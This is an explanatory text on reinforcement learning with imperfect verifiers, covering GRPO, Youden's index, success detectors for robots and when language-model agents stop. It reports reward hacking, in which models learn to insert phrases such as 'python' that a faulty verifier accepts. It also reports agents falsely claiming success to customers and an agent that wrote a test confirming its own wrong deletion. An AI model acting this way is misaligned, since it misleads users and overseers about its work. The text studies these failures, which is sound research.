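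Minsky ran into this problem with his own learning machine, the Snarc, which he describes in *Reinforcement and Reward*. Rewarding only the last few moves before a success would have limited the machine to problems with short solutions. Rewarding moves over a longer period also strengthened the bad ones, and the good and bad effects tended to cancel out.

Newell's solution was to break a problem into subgoals and reward each one separately. At every move, Arthur Samuel's checkers program estimated the value of a position directly, then again by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to correct its estimates. The learning target for the robot at the door similarly lets the learner update its estimate of an action's value before the final reward arrives.

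### Comparing answers within a group

A widely used method for training language models does without such intermediate signals. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model is the policy and each answer is a candidate. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight.
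2. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program calculates how far each reward is from the group's average.
4. It changes the model's weights slightly, so that answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

The standard version measures the distance in step 3 in standard deviations:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

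If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces a passing answer more strongly when fewer answers pass.

GRPO doesn't solve the credit-assignment problem, because it gives every word of an answer the same advantage. A right answer reached through a mistake therefore reinforces the mistake too. The method relies on averages over many answers, so a step that makes success more likely gains a little each time, while one that appears equally often in right and wrong answers gains nothing in the long run. Newell's doubt proved too pessimistic here, partly because these models have learned from large amounts of text before this training and already solve some of the problems.

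If all the answers in a group fail, or all pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that such groups are common even with a correct verifier. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of passing, the probability that all the answers in a group of eight fail is 0.99⁸, or 92 percent. For a group of 64, it is still 53 percent.

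### Getting a first success

One remedy is to start with easier problems. At a success rate of 50 percent, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight have identical rewards. Minsky recommended a graded sequence in which the learner can solve the first problem with its initial resources and each later one by combining methods it has already learned. But someone has to provide suitable easier problems, and the learner must be able to transfer what it learns from them.

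For a particular hard problem, raising the group size from 8 to 64 also increases the chance of a mixed group from 8 to 47 percent, but it requires eight times as many answers. Dividing those 64 answers evenly among eight problems of the same difficulty would produce 0.62 mixed groups on average, slightly more than the 0.47 from a single large group.

A failed attempt can also count as a success at a different goal. Suppose a robot tries to push a box to the door and pushes it to the window instead. The training program can change the goal in its records to "push the box to the window" and give the attempt a reward of 1. Robotics researchers call this hindsight experience replay. Similarly, a program that sorts a list in the wrong order would be correct if the request had been for that order. The method needs a family of related goals and a way to tell which one the learner reached. It wouldn't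 help the lock's owner, because knowing that 0999 would open some other lock doesn't help open this one.

### Why learning follows the sign of Youden's index

So far we have assumed that the verifier is right. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with a verifier that makes random mistakes. In their model, whether these mistakes only slow learning or also change its outcome depends on the verifier's Youden index, J.

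We can derive this for a single problem that the model gets right with probability p. As before, the check accepts a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones, so J = a − b.

1. The average reward is m = pa + (1 − p)b. A right answer earns a on average, which is (1 − p)J above m. A wrong answer earns b on average, which is pJ below m.
2. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by σ gives the average advantages, and the difference between those of right and wrong answers is J/σ.
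3. In this simplified model, a single number z controls p through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Reinforcing a right answer raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and reinforcing a wrong one lowers it in proportion to p. Averaged over all answers, the change in z is proportional to p(1 − p) × J/σ.
4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Multiplying the last two results gives

speed at which p changes = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

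where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Rad and colleagues write this equation for the share of wrong answers, which only reverses its sign.

As long as p is between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so right answers become more common if J is positive, become rarer if J is negative, and don't change in frequency on average if J is zero. The false positive rate alone doesn't determine the direction of change, because comparing answers with the group average cancels any reward that right and wrong answers receive equally often.

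The equation also shows that learning can't start if p is 0, however good the verifier is, because the model never produces a right answer to reinforce. A very small p is almost as bad. If the model succeeds once in a million tries, only about one in 15,600 groups of 64 answers contains a right one. With a perfect verifier, learning is fastest at p = 1/2, where it is more than 100 times as fast as at p = 0.01.

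The equation treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on easier problems can therefore raise p on a hard problem even if the model has never solved it, which is why ordering problems from easy to hard can work.

### The theory in an experiment

Rad and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, using 10,239 Python programming problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. Unit tests gave the true verdict on each answer, and the experimenters flipped these verdicts at random with chosen probabilities. Training went through the problems twice, in 1,410 steps. The table shows the average success rate over five runs on 594 other problems. The success rate before training was about 12.8 percent.

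| Youden's index | False positive rate | False negative rate | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change fits the theory in every row. But at an index of −0.1, the success rate fell almost to zero, which is surprisingly far for a verifier that is only slightly misleading. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores 0. That would add more false negatives and lower the index further.

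The two rows with an index of 0.3 show that the index alone doesn't determine the speed, because false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to the speed of learning near the end of training, but their formulas for that stage favour the verifier without false negatives, which did worse here. The factor σ offers a better explanation. At a success rate of 13 percent, σ is about 0.19 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.44 for the one with only false positives, so the equation predicts faster learning with only false negatives. The predicted difference is smaller with groups of only eight answers.

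The experiment was too short to test the claim that all verifiers with a positive index lead to the same final result. After two passes, the success rates still ranged from 14.6 to 20.8 percent, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell what rates longer training would have produced.

### Training has no natural end

Even in the theory, the share of wrong answers shrinks but never reaches zero, so there is no step at which the model has finished learning. If the verifier rejects some right answers, the share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, so doubling the steps halves it. If the verifier rejects no right answers, the share falls in proportion to 1/t², so doubling the steps cuts it to a quarter.

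The average reward doesn't reveal this point either. If a verifier accepts only 90 percent of correct answers, a model that is always right earns an average reward of 0.9, the same as a model that is right 90 percent of the time earns from a perfect verifier. Developers therefore have to use a budget or a score on held-out problems to decide when to end training.

Many training programs also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a fixed share of wrong answers, where the penalty balances the reward. Verifier mistakes weaken the reward relative to the penalty, so they can lower the final success rate as well as slow training.

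### Correcting for known mistakes

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, had already studied random verifier mistakes three months earlier. Their equations contain the same index, but they used it to correct the training. If developers know both error rates, they can replace each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − b) / (a − b)

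If a checker accepts right answers with probability a = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability b = 0.2, subtracting b from its verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no) and dividing by J = a − b corrects the reward for these errors. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.29. The average reward is 1 for a right answer (0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, up to rounding) and 0 for a wrong one. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies random variation in the reward, so training can become unstable.

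The other correction needs only the false negative rate, here 0.1. It gives accepted answers a weight of 0.1 and rejected ones a weight of −0.9. Right answers then get an average weight of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and wrong ones get −0.7, so the model learns by moving away from wrong answers. The training program can estimate the false negative rate by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second verifier.

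GRPO normally compares each reward with the group average, which removes any constant that is added to all rewards or multiplies them. This would cancel Cai and colleagues' corrections, so they apply the corrections later in the calculation.

In one test, the verifier accepted 20 percent of wrong answers and rejected 5 percent of right answers in common formats and 45 percent in other formats. Its index was positive for both groups of formats because it still accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. The theory predicts that training with a fixed positive index improves the model, perhaps slowly. But without a correction, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3 to 17.6 percent. With one correction it rose to 31.2 percent, and with the other to 31.9 percent. Both corrections assume the same error rates for every format, which was not true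 in this test, so part of the gain may come from their different way of calculating updates.

### Random rewards that seemed to work

Gupta and Joshi report that in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), training on random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A reward decided by a coin toss should teach nothing, because it accepts right and wrong answers equally often and so has an index of zero. The gains from random rewards were mostly limited to Qwen models, and they largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

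One explanation is contamination, in which Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training and again found a gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed 54.6 percent of the problems from memory and Llama 3.8 percent, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the prompt format probably made the untrained model look worse than it was, which would exaggerate any improvement.

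Other explanations concern clipping, GRPO's limit on how much a single update can change an answer's probability. The original explanation was that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It also argues that its own training problems weren't contaminated, because they don't appear among Qwen's listed sources. But Qwen could still have seen the MATH-500 problems.

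*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) focuses on what the model can already do. If a prompt leads the model to produce useful behaviour, some random updates will reinforce it. In one experiment, researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of words and symbols. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

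None of this contradicts the derivation, which describes the average effect of many small updates and assumes that clipping barely affects it. In the coding experiment, where the verifier had an index of zero, the success rate rose by only 0.6 points. But the random-reward results show that a higher benchmark score after training doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the verifier. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing against a random reward and testing on problems newer than the model. They also found that of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so much of the other evidence about noisy verifiers could have the same weakness.

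### A check to learn from and a check to stop on

In the coding experiment, the verifier with an index of 0.7 accepted 90 percent of right programs and 20 percent of wrong ones. It raised the success rate from 12.8 to 18.6 percent, almost three quarters of the gain from a perfect verifier. But it can be nearly useless as a signal to stop when right answers are rare. If a model writes 10,000 answers and 1 percent are right, the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 4 percent of the answers it accepts are right.

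A search that stops at the first yes would therefore be wrong about 96% of the time. A learner can still use this verifier, because learning only requires that right and wrong answers pass at different rates.

As the model improves, the same verifier becomes more reliable as a signal to stop:

| Share of answers that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 33% |
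| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 98% |

A verifier can also be reliable enough for stopping a search but too strict to be much use for training. Suppose it accepts 5 percent of right answers and no wrong ones. A search can safely stop at the first answer it accepts. But if only 1 percent of answers are right, the verifier rejects all eight answers in 99.6 percent of groups, so the learner has both accepted and rejected answers to compare in only about one group in 250.

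With the more lenient verifier, 84 percent of groups contain both accepted and rejected answers. But in about nine out of ten of these groups, every answer is wrong, and training reinforces the ones that happened to pass. If the verifier's mistakes are random, different wrong answers are reinforced each time and the updates cancel out on average, but they don't cancel out if it keeps accepting the same kind of wrong answer.

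### When one kind of wrong answer always passes

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, the models improved from about 20 percent accuracy to about 90 percent. The researchers then introduced specific mistakes into the verifier. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory predicts.

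Consistent false negatives also only delayed learning if the model could avoid them. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify the text. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Consistent false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the models learned to start with it. Their reasoning stayed mostly correct, but their accuracy levelled off early because every answer soon passed, leaving no differences in reward to learn from. When the word was "python", the models learned to write what looked like computer code and make up its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared to 85.6 percent with a correct verifier.

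Youden's index doesn't predict this collapse. The "python" verifier accepted every right answer, so its true positive rate was 100 percent and its index could not fall below zero. Under the rule for random errors, training should at worst have left accuracy unchanged.

Suppose that in a group of eight answers, one is right, three are wrong but contain "python", and four are wrong without it. The first four pass and each gets an advantage of +1, while the others get −1. Training therefore reinforces the code-like behaviour three times as often as the correct arithmetic. Once all the answers contain "python", they all pass and their advantages are zero, so training doesn't correct the model.

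Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases and found that the outcome depended mainly on how common a phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were right more or less often than average. Phrases associated with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common, but usually disappeared before doing harm if they were rare.

The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the training outcome. One verifier accepted answers within a set distance of the correct number, above or below. Another accepted only those on one side, so it made fewer mistakes at first. The one-sided verifier led to worse results because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

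With a correct verifier on every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required a correct verifier on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the phrase that made the faulty verifier accept wrong answers, but they learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

The experimenters designed these mistakes, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar cases with existing verifiers. One language model used as a judge accepted answers with certain opening phrases, and eventually 94 percent of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Learned success detectors for robots can have exploitable flaws too. In another study in the survey, however, weak unit tests let some wrong programs pass, which raised the training reward but didn't affect accuracy on held-out problems. These false positives didn't become more common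 over 800 steps, so the model apparently hadn't learned to exploit them.

A developer who watched only the training reward could mistake the "python" run for a success, because the reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell almost to zero. Testing on held-out problems reveals such a collapse only if the test rejects the wrong answers that the training check accepted.

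## How do robots and software agents find out that they have finished?

The "python" collapse was easy to detect because sums have known answers. A robot putting a cup on a shelf has no known answer to compare its result against, so something must check the cup and the shelf to decide whether the job is done. This check usually relies on a measured distance, a classifier trained to recognize success, or a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and text.

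### Measuring, recognising or asking

A distance check returns yes if, for example, the cup is within two centimetres of its place on the shelf. It needs the cup's position, which is always available in a simulator but which a robot in a kitchen has to estimate from its cameras. The check can also miss part of the goal, because the cup may be in the right place while the gripper still holds it. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI models control a simulated two-armed robot and checked the results with the simulator's data. In six of 491 failed attempts, the only unmet condition concerned the final state of the gripper. A check on the object's position alone would probably have accepted those six.

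A classifier removes the need for the measurement. The user collects examples of the finished task, and a program learns to tell them from other situations. The user doesn't have to show how to do the task. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* for a simulated arm that had to push a cylinder to a goal. The arm received small camera images and joint readings, and the classifier learned from 10,000 examples of success.

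A vision-language model doesn't need new examples for each task. It takes the robot's instruction and some video frames, and outputs whether the robot followed the instruction. This makes it the most convenient of the three, but its reliability varies greatly from task to task.

### How a policy learns to fool a classifier

A classifier can be accurate on every image its developers tested and still mislead a robot that learns from it. Suppose the successful examples show a cup on a shelf, and the negative examples all show it on the table, where a robot moving at random usually leaves it. The classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by checking only that the cup is not on the table. If the robot gets a reward whenever the classifier returns yes, it can earn the reward by knocking the cup to the floor.

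The mistake may be very rare at first, because a robot moving at random seldom knocks the cup down. But training makes the mistake more likely each time it happens, so the policy drifts towards situations that the classifier wrongly accepts. The classifier never learned about these situations because the random robot hardly ever reached them.

Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier on what the policy is doing now:

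1. The robot acts according to its current policy and records the situations it reaches.
2. The classifier learns to separate the user's examples of success from these new situations, which count as negative examples.
3. The policy changes so as to get higher scores from the new classifier.
4. The procedure returns to step 1.

If the robot starts knocking cups to the floor, images of cups on the floor become negative examples in the next round. Those images then score lower, so the robot has to find another outcome that resembles the user's examples.

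Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier that they trained once, using negative examples from a random policy. They also tested a learner that received the true verdict, a reward of 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs, so lower numbers are better. The learners in these runs tried to satisfy the classifier at every moment.

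| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Crawl to a goal on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder to a goal | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The crawling robot started three metres from its goal, so the fixed classifier barely helped it. In a second version, where the robot had to satisfy the classifier only once per episode, it finished on average 3.93 metres from the goal, farther away than it started.

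On two of the three tasks, VICE did better than learning from the true verdict, although it had less information. The true verdict is 0 everywhere outside the goal region, while VICE's classifier gives higher scores to situations that look more like success, so it also works as a progress signal.

But this kind of training makes the classifier less useful as a signal to stop. When the robot reaches the goal, its successes also become negative examples. A plain classifier trained on equal numbers of identical-looking successes from the user and the robot can do no better than score them all at one half. A falling score can therefore mean either that the classifier has learned to reject a false success or that the robot has learned the task. The developers need a separate test, such as the distances in the table, to tell which.

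### How reliable are vision-language judges?

Researchers often report balanced accuracy for success detectors. This is the average of the share of successes that the detector accepts and the share of failures that it rejects, so a detector that guesses scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy equals (a + 1 − b)/2, where a is the true positive rate and b is the false positive rate. Youden's index, a − b, is therefore twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

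*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen public sources. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used failures that researchers caused deliberately. The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, equivalent to a Youden's index of 0.54.

The detectors did well when an object's movement showed the outcome, and badly when the outcome depended on contact between two parts. A peg that stops a millimetre short looks almost the same as one that is fully in. On precise assembly tasks, no detector scored above 0.60, which corresponds to an index of only 0.2.

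Combining detectors helped little. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, and the vote scored only 0.55 on the assembly tasks. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised Gemini's score from 0.773 to 0.797. This corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Special training can make a detector score better on its developers' tests than it does elsewhere. *Guardian* (2025) presents a detector that recognised 91 percent of successful attempts and 76 percent of failed ones on its developers' test sets, a balanced accuracy of 0.835. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.63 across the sources in FailBench. Navasardyan and colleagues found that every detector trained specially on robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

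A newer detector shows a similar difference. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a vision-language model on 52,598 records of robot attempts. On new attempts by the same type of robot, its balanced accuracy was 95.2 percent. For robots and laboratories it hadn't seen, Chen instead reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. The trained model reached 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the same model without this training. The training apparently taught the model to judge attempts by one type of robot rather than to recognize success in general.

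Detectors also differ in which mistakes they make. The reasoning that Navasardyan and colleagues examined tended to favour success when the evidence was unclear. The judge in *OSCAR* (2026), a project that generates robot videos, tended to favour failure. On 100 real clips, it accepted 66 percent of the successes and only 10 percent of the failures.

The stricter judge is safer for a robot that retries until it gets a yes. If each try has a 10 percent chance of success and the judges' errors are random, the formula for faulty checks gives a 42 percent chance that the OSCAR judge's first yes is correct. With Guardian's original rates, the chance is 30 percent, although Guardian has a higher Youden's index (0.67 against 0.56).

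### Reaching the goal and running out of time

As with the robot at the door, the learning target is the reward alone when the task truly ends, but it also includes the discounted value of the next situation when the task is cut off. In a longer task, confusing a true ending with a cut-off can distort the estimates so much that the robot chooses the wrong action.

Suppose a patrol robot earns 1 for every step it walks, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it can walk forever, the true value of walking is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. The training software restarts the robot after every 100 steps, and the robot can't see the clock. A program that mistakes the restart for a true ending uses a target of 1 for one step in every hundred and 1 + 0.99V for the rest. On average, its estimate V therefore satisfies

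V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

which gives V ≈ 50, half the true value. If the robot could also end its patrol at any time for a single reward of 60, this program would choose to quit, although walking on is worth 100.

The opposite mistake, treating a finished task as if it continued, makes the value estimate too high. Suppose a robot starts one move from a door and earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel there, which completes the task. The correct target is 1. The software then returns the robot to its starting point for the next episode. If the program treats this reset as part of the same episode, with a discount factor of 0.9, its estimate satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V. This gives V = 10, because the program counts an endless series of deliveries instead of one.

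Some time limits are part of the task. A football match ends after its allotted time, and a goal that a team might have scored later is worth nothing. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a learner in such a task must not count value from situations it can no longer reach. For tasks without a natural time limit, *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements from treating the limit as an interruption rather than the end of the task, especially for two simulated walkers, Ant and HalfCheetah, which often reach the limit.

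### The agent loop

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. It usually works in a loop:

1. The software gives the model the task and a record of everything so far.
2. The model chooses an action.
3. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop starts again unless the model has declared the task done, an outside test has passed, or the budget has run out.

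An agent that decides for itself when to stop is using its own judgement as the success test. In CodeActionBench, the agents had to call a function named "done" and report whether they had succeeded. A hidden verifier then checked the outcome but gave them no feedback. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra called "done" in 72 of 75 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 hit a budget limit in 69 of its 75 attempts without reporting success or failure. The budget also ended four attempts by Claude Opus 5 in which the robot had reached the goal but the agent had not reported it.

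The loop can go wrong in four ways: the agent stops too early, claims success falsely, keeps working after it has succeeded, or repeats the same steps. One run can contain several of these errors, but detecting them requires different evidence. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the output meets the requirements, so detecting it requires a success test. It also defines a "termination miss", in which the agent keeps acting after producing its final answer. We can detect this from the log alone, provided we can tell which answer was final.

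### Stopping too early

*Incident-Arena* (2026) gives agents an hour to repair a faulty computer system. In 1,638 of 2,967 episodes, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 966 of these episodes passed. In 343 of the others, the agent made the right repair but stopped before the system had recovered, treating the repair itself as proof that it had worked. The agents had time to wait, since they typically took their first correct action after 3.3 minutes.

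Coding agents also stop before their time runs out. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether agents can keep building on their own code over a series of steps, each with a time limit. Only 12 percent of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. When a model passed a step in some sessions and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. These results don't show whether more time would help, because agents that fail seldom use all the time they have.

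The rule for ending a session can sometimes cause errors, because an agent that omits a required signal can look like one that has finished or given up. In one experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents had to report their progress with a marker. Missing markers ended 22.7 percent of sessions, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6 percent.

### Claiming success falsely

An agent that stops early does less harm if it admits that the task is unfinished. In a labeled sample of 2,157 final reports from *Multi-step SWE*, however, agents reported 52 percent of failed steps and 73 percent of passed steps as complete without mentioning any problem. As a success test, such a report has a Youden's index (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of only 0.21. About 35 percent of all steps passed, compared with 43 percent of those with such a report, so the report added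 very little information. The two Claude models admitted gaps in 68 and 52 percent of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37 percent.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In one example, an agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no such change. Of the failed conversations, 45 percent of those about airline tasks and 47 percent of those about retail ended with a false claim of success. By model, the share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers. Qwen's reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action must have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

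For telecom tasks, the share was only 3 percent. The simulated customers could check the state of the system themselves, which may discourage false claims. But only the telecom tasks had that feature, so another difference between them and the other two sets may explain the result. Advani identified false claims by searching the final messages for certain phrases, a method that agreed with human labels in 91.5 percent of 200 conversations.

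A second benchmark doesn't require interpreting phrases, because its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed attempts that had an explicit status. These agents used older models, such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded "success" when they finished.

### Working on after success

To find out when agents first reach a solution, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the state of the code after every step. They later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version, so the agents never saw the results. If a run has S steps and the code first passes at step F, then

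termination lag = S − F

and dividing this by S gives the share of the run that came after the first correct version. The table shows medians for successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose flawed tests we met earlier.

| Model | First correct step | Termination lag | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 steps | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 steps | 60% |
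| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 steps | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 steps | 36% |

Some of this work was useful, because the agent can't see the hidden tests and doesn't yet have grounds for stopping when it first writes the right code. In the settings that Cim and colleagues analysed, 48 to 63 percent of the later steps were checks, such as running tests, and another 15 to 29 percent involved reading files and searching the code.

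An agent that keeps working after it has solved a problem can also undo the solution. In 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct version, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent later broke it and submitted wrong code. In *Incident-Arena*, this happened in 329 of the 1,638 episodes with a complete repair, or 20 percent. For example, some agents fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

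Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, asked whether simple stopping rules could save some of this effort. They recorded about 6,000 runs by eight models and calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped earlier. After its own tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average. In mini-SWE-agent, one of the two agent programs they used, these extra commands accounted for 42 percent of the cost of those runs, yet in 80 to 87 percent of the runs the model submitted the code it already had when the tests passed.

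One rule stops the agent when its tests pass twice with no change to the program in between. On 386 new runs, this cut the cost by 23 percent and the success rate by one percentage point. Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to two points, but the data weren't precise enough to rule out a larger one. Running the same test again adds little evidence that the program is right, just as trying a code again didn't help with the worn wheel. The second pass does show that the agent found nothing to change after the first.

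Whether such a rule does harm depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang and colleagues give the formula

loss in success rate = r × u × d

where r is the share of runs the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its code, and d is the net share of these changes that would have turned wrong code into right code. Suppose a rule stops 80 of 100 runs, and the agent would have changed its code in 32 of them. If five changes would have repaired the code and two would have broken it, the rule loses three successes. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more code than they repaired, so stopping early raised its success rate.

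Reasoning models behave similarly even without tools. They write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and they often continue after reaching a first candidate answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) split the reasoning of eight models on mathematics problems at the first candidate answer. The text after that point made up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the total but improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percent. Most of it confirmed the existing answer. The models also rechecked their answers more on easy problems than on difficult ones, where one would expect checking to be more useful.

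### Repeating the same steps

An agent without a solution can also fail to stop. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that last changed the code at step 66. It then ran one set of tests 22 times and a single test 18 times until its budget ran out, even though the tests correctly reported a failure.

How often agents repeat themselves depends on what counts as repetition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts three or more identical actions in a row, which occurred in 12.4 percent of one model's samples. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as repetition only if both its action and its result match those of an earlier step. In its example, an agent has to find unvisited servers and mark them as visited. It searches three times without marking anything, so it gets the same server each time.

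*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated if the agent has already taken the same action in the same situation at least twice. The table shows how tasks with such steps turned out in three environments.

| Environment | Tasks with repeated steps | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 44 of 134 | 30 (68%) |
| MapReader | 64 of 100 | 61 (95%) |
| Cooking | 51 of 100 | 44 (86%) |

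When a perceptron returns to earlier weights, this proves that its task is impossible. The same is not true when an agent repeats a step, because its record keeps growing and its model often chooses partly at random, so it may break out of the loop. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), agents try to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 Pro returned to earlier pages in 13 percent of the easy tasks and recovered in 62 percent of those cases. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B each looped in 73 percent of the medium tasks, but Kimi recovered in 29 percent of those tasks and Llama in 17 percent.

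An agent that breaks out of a loop of repeated actions has still used some of its limited moves. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) gave a language model a mechanical lockbox with joints that block one another. The model often cycled through the same joints, and although it eventually broke out of these loops, it frequently ran out of moves before opening the box. It probably repeated itself partly because a failed attempt leaves the box unchanged, so the model gets no new information that might suggest a different move.

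Repetition can also be useful. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 percent of its successful investigations and 59 percent of its failed ones. Repeated checks of a server that is still restarting give the same result, but more checks like these might have helped the agents in *Incident-Arena* that left before the system recovered. A rule that stops every repeating agent would prevent such waiting, so it would be safer to treat repetition as a signal to get help or try another method.

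### Self-assessment, outside tests and judges

We can use the same two error rates to compare an agent's own verdict with a judge's. The table combines figures from several of the works above. For CodeActionBench, an attempt in which the agent doesn't claim success counts as a "no".

| Source of the yes | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents' reports, *Multi-step SWE* | 73% | 52% | 0.21 |
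| GPT-6 Astra on its own robot tasks | 98% | 15% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 5 on its own robot tasks | 97% | 34% | 0.63 |
| *Guardian* on recordings of robots | 91% | 24% | 0.67 |
| *OSCAR*'s judge on recordings of robots | 66% | 10% | 0.56 |

The tasks differ, so the table can't show which source is best in general, and Astra's false positive rate comes from only 20 failed attempts. But self-assessment is clearly useful sometimes. Of Astra's 57 reports of success on robot tasks, 54 were correct. For Opus, run with the benchmark's own software, 36 of 49 were correct.

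An agent's self-assessment is least reliable when its mistake also affects its test. *RepoClean* (2026) asks agents to remove obsolete code from software projects. In one case, the model Kimi deleted code that the program still needed, then wrote a test to check that it was gone. That test passed, and more tests of the same kind would have passed too, but one of the project's existing test files, which had passed before, now failed.

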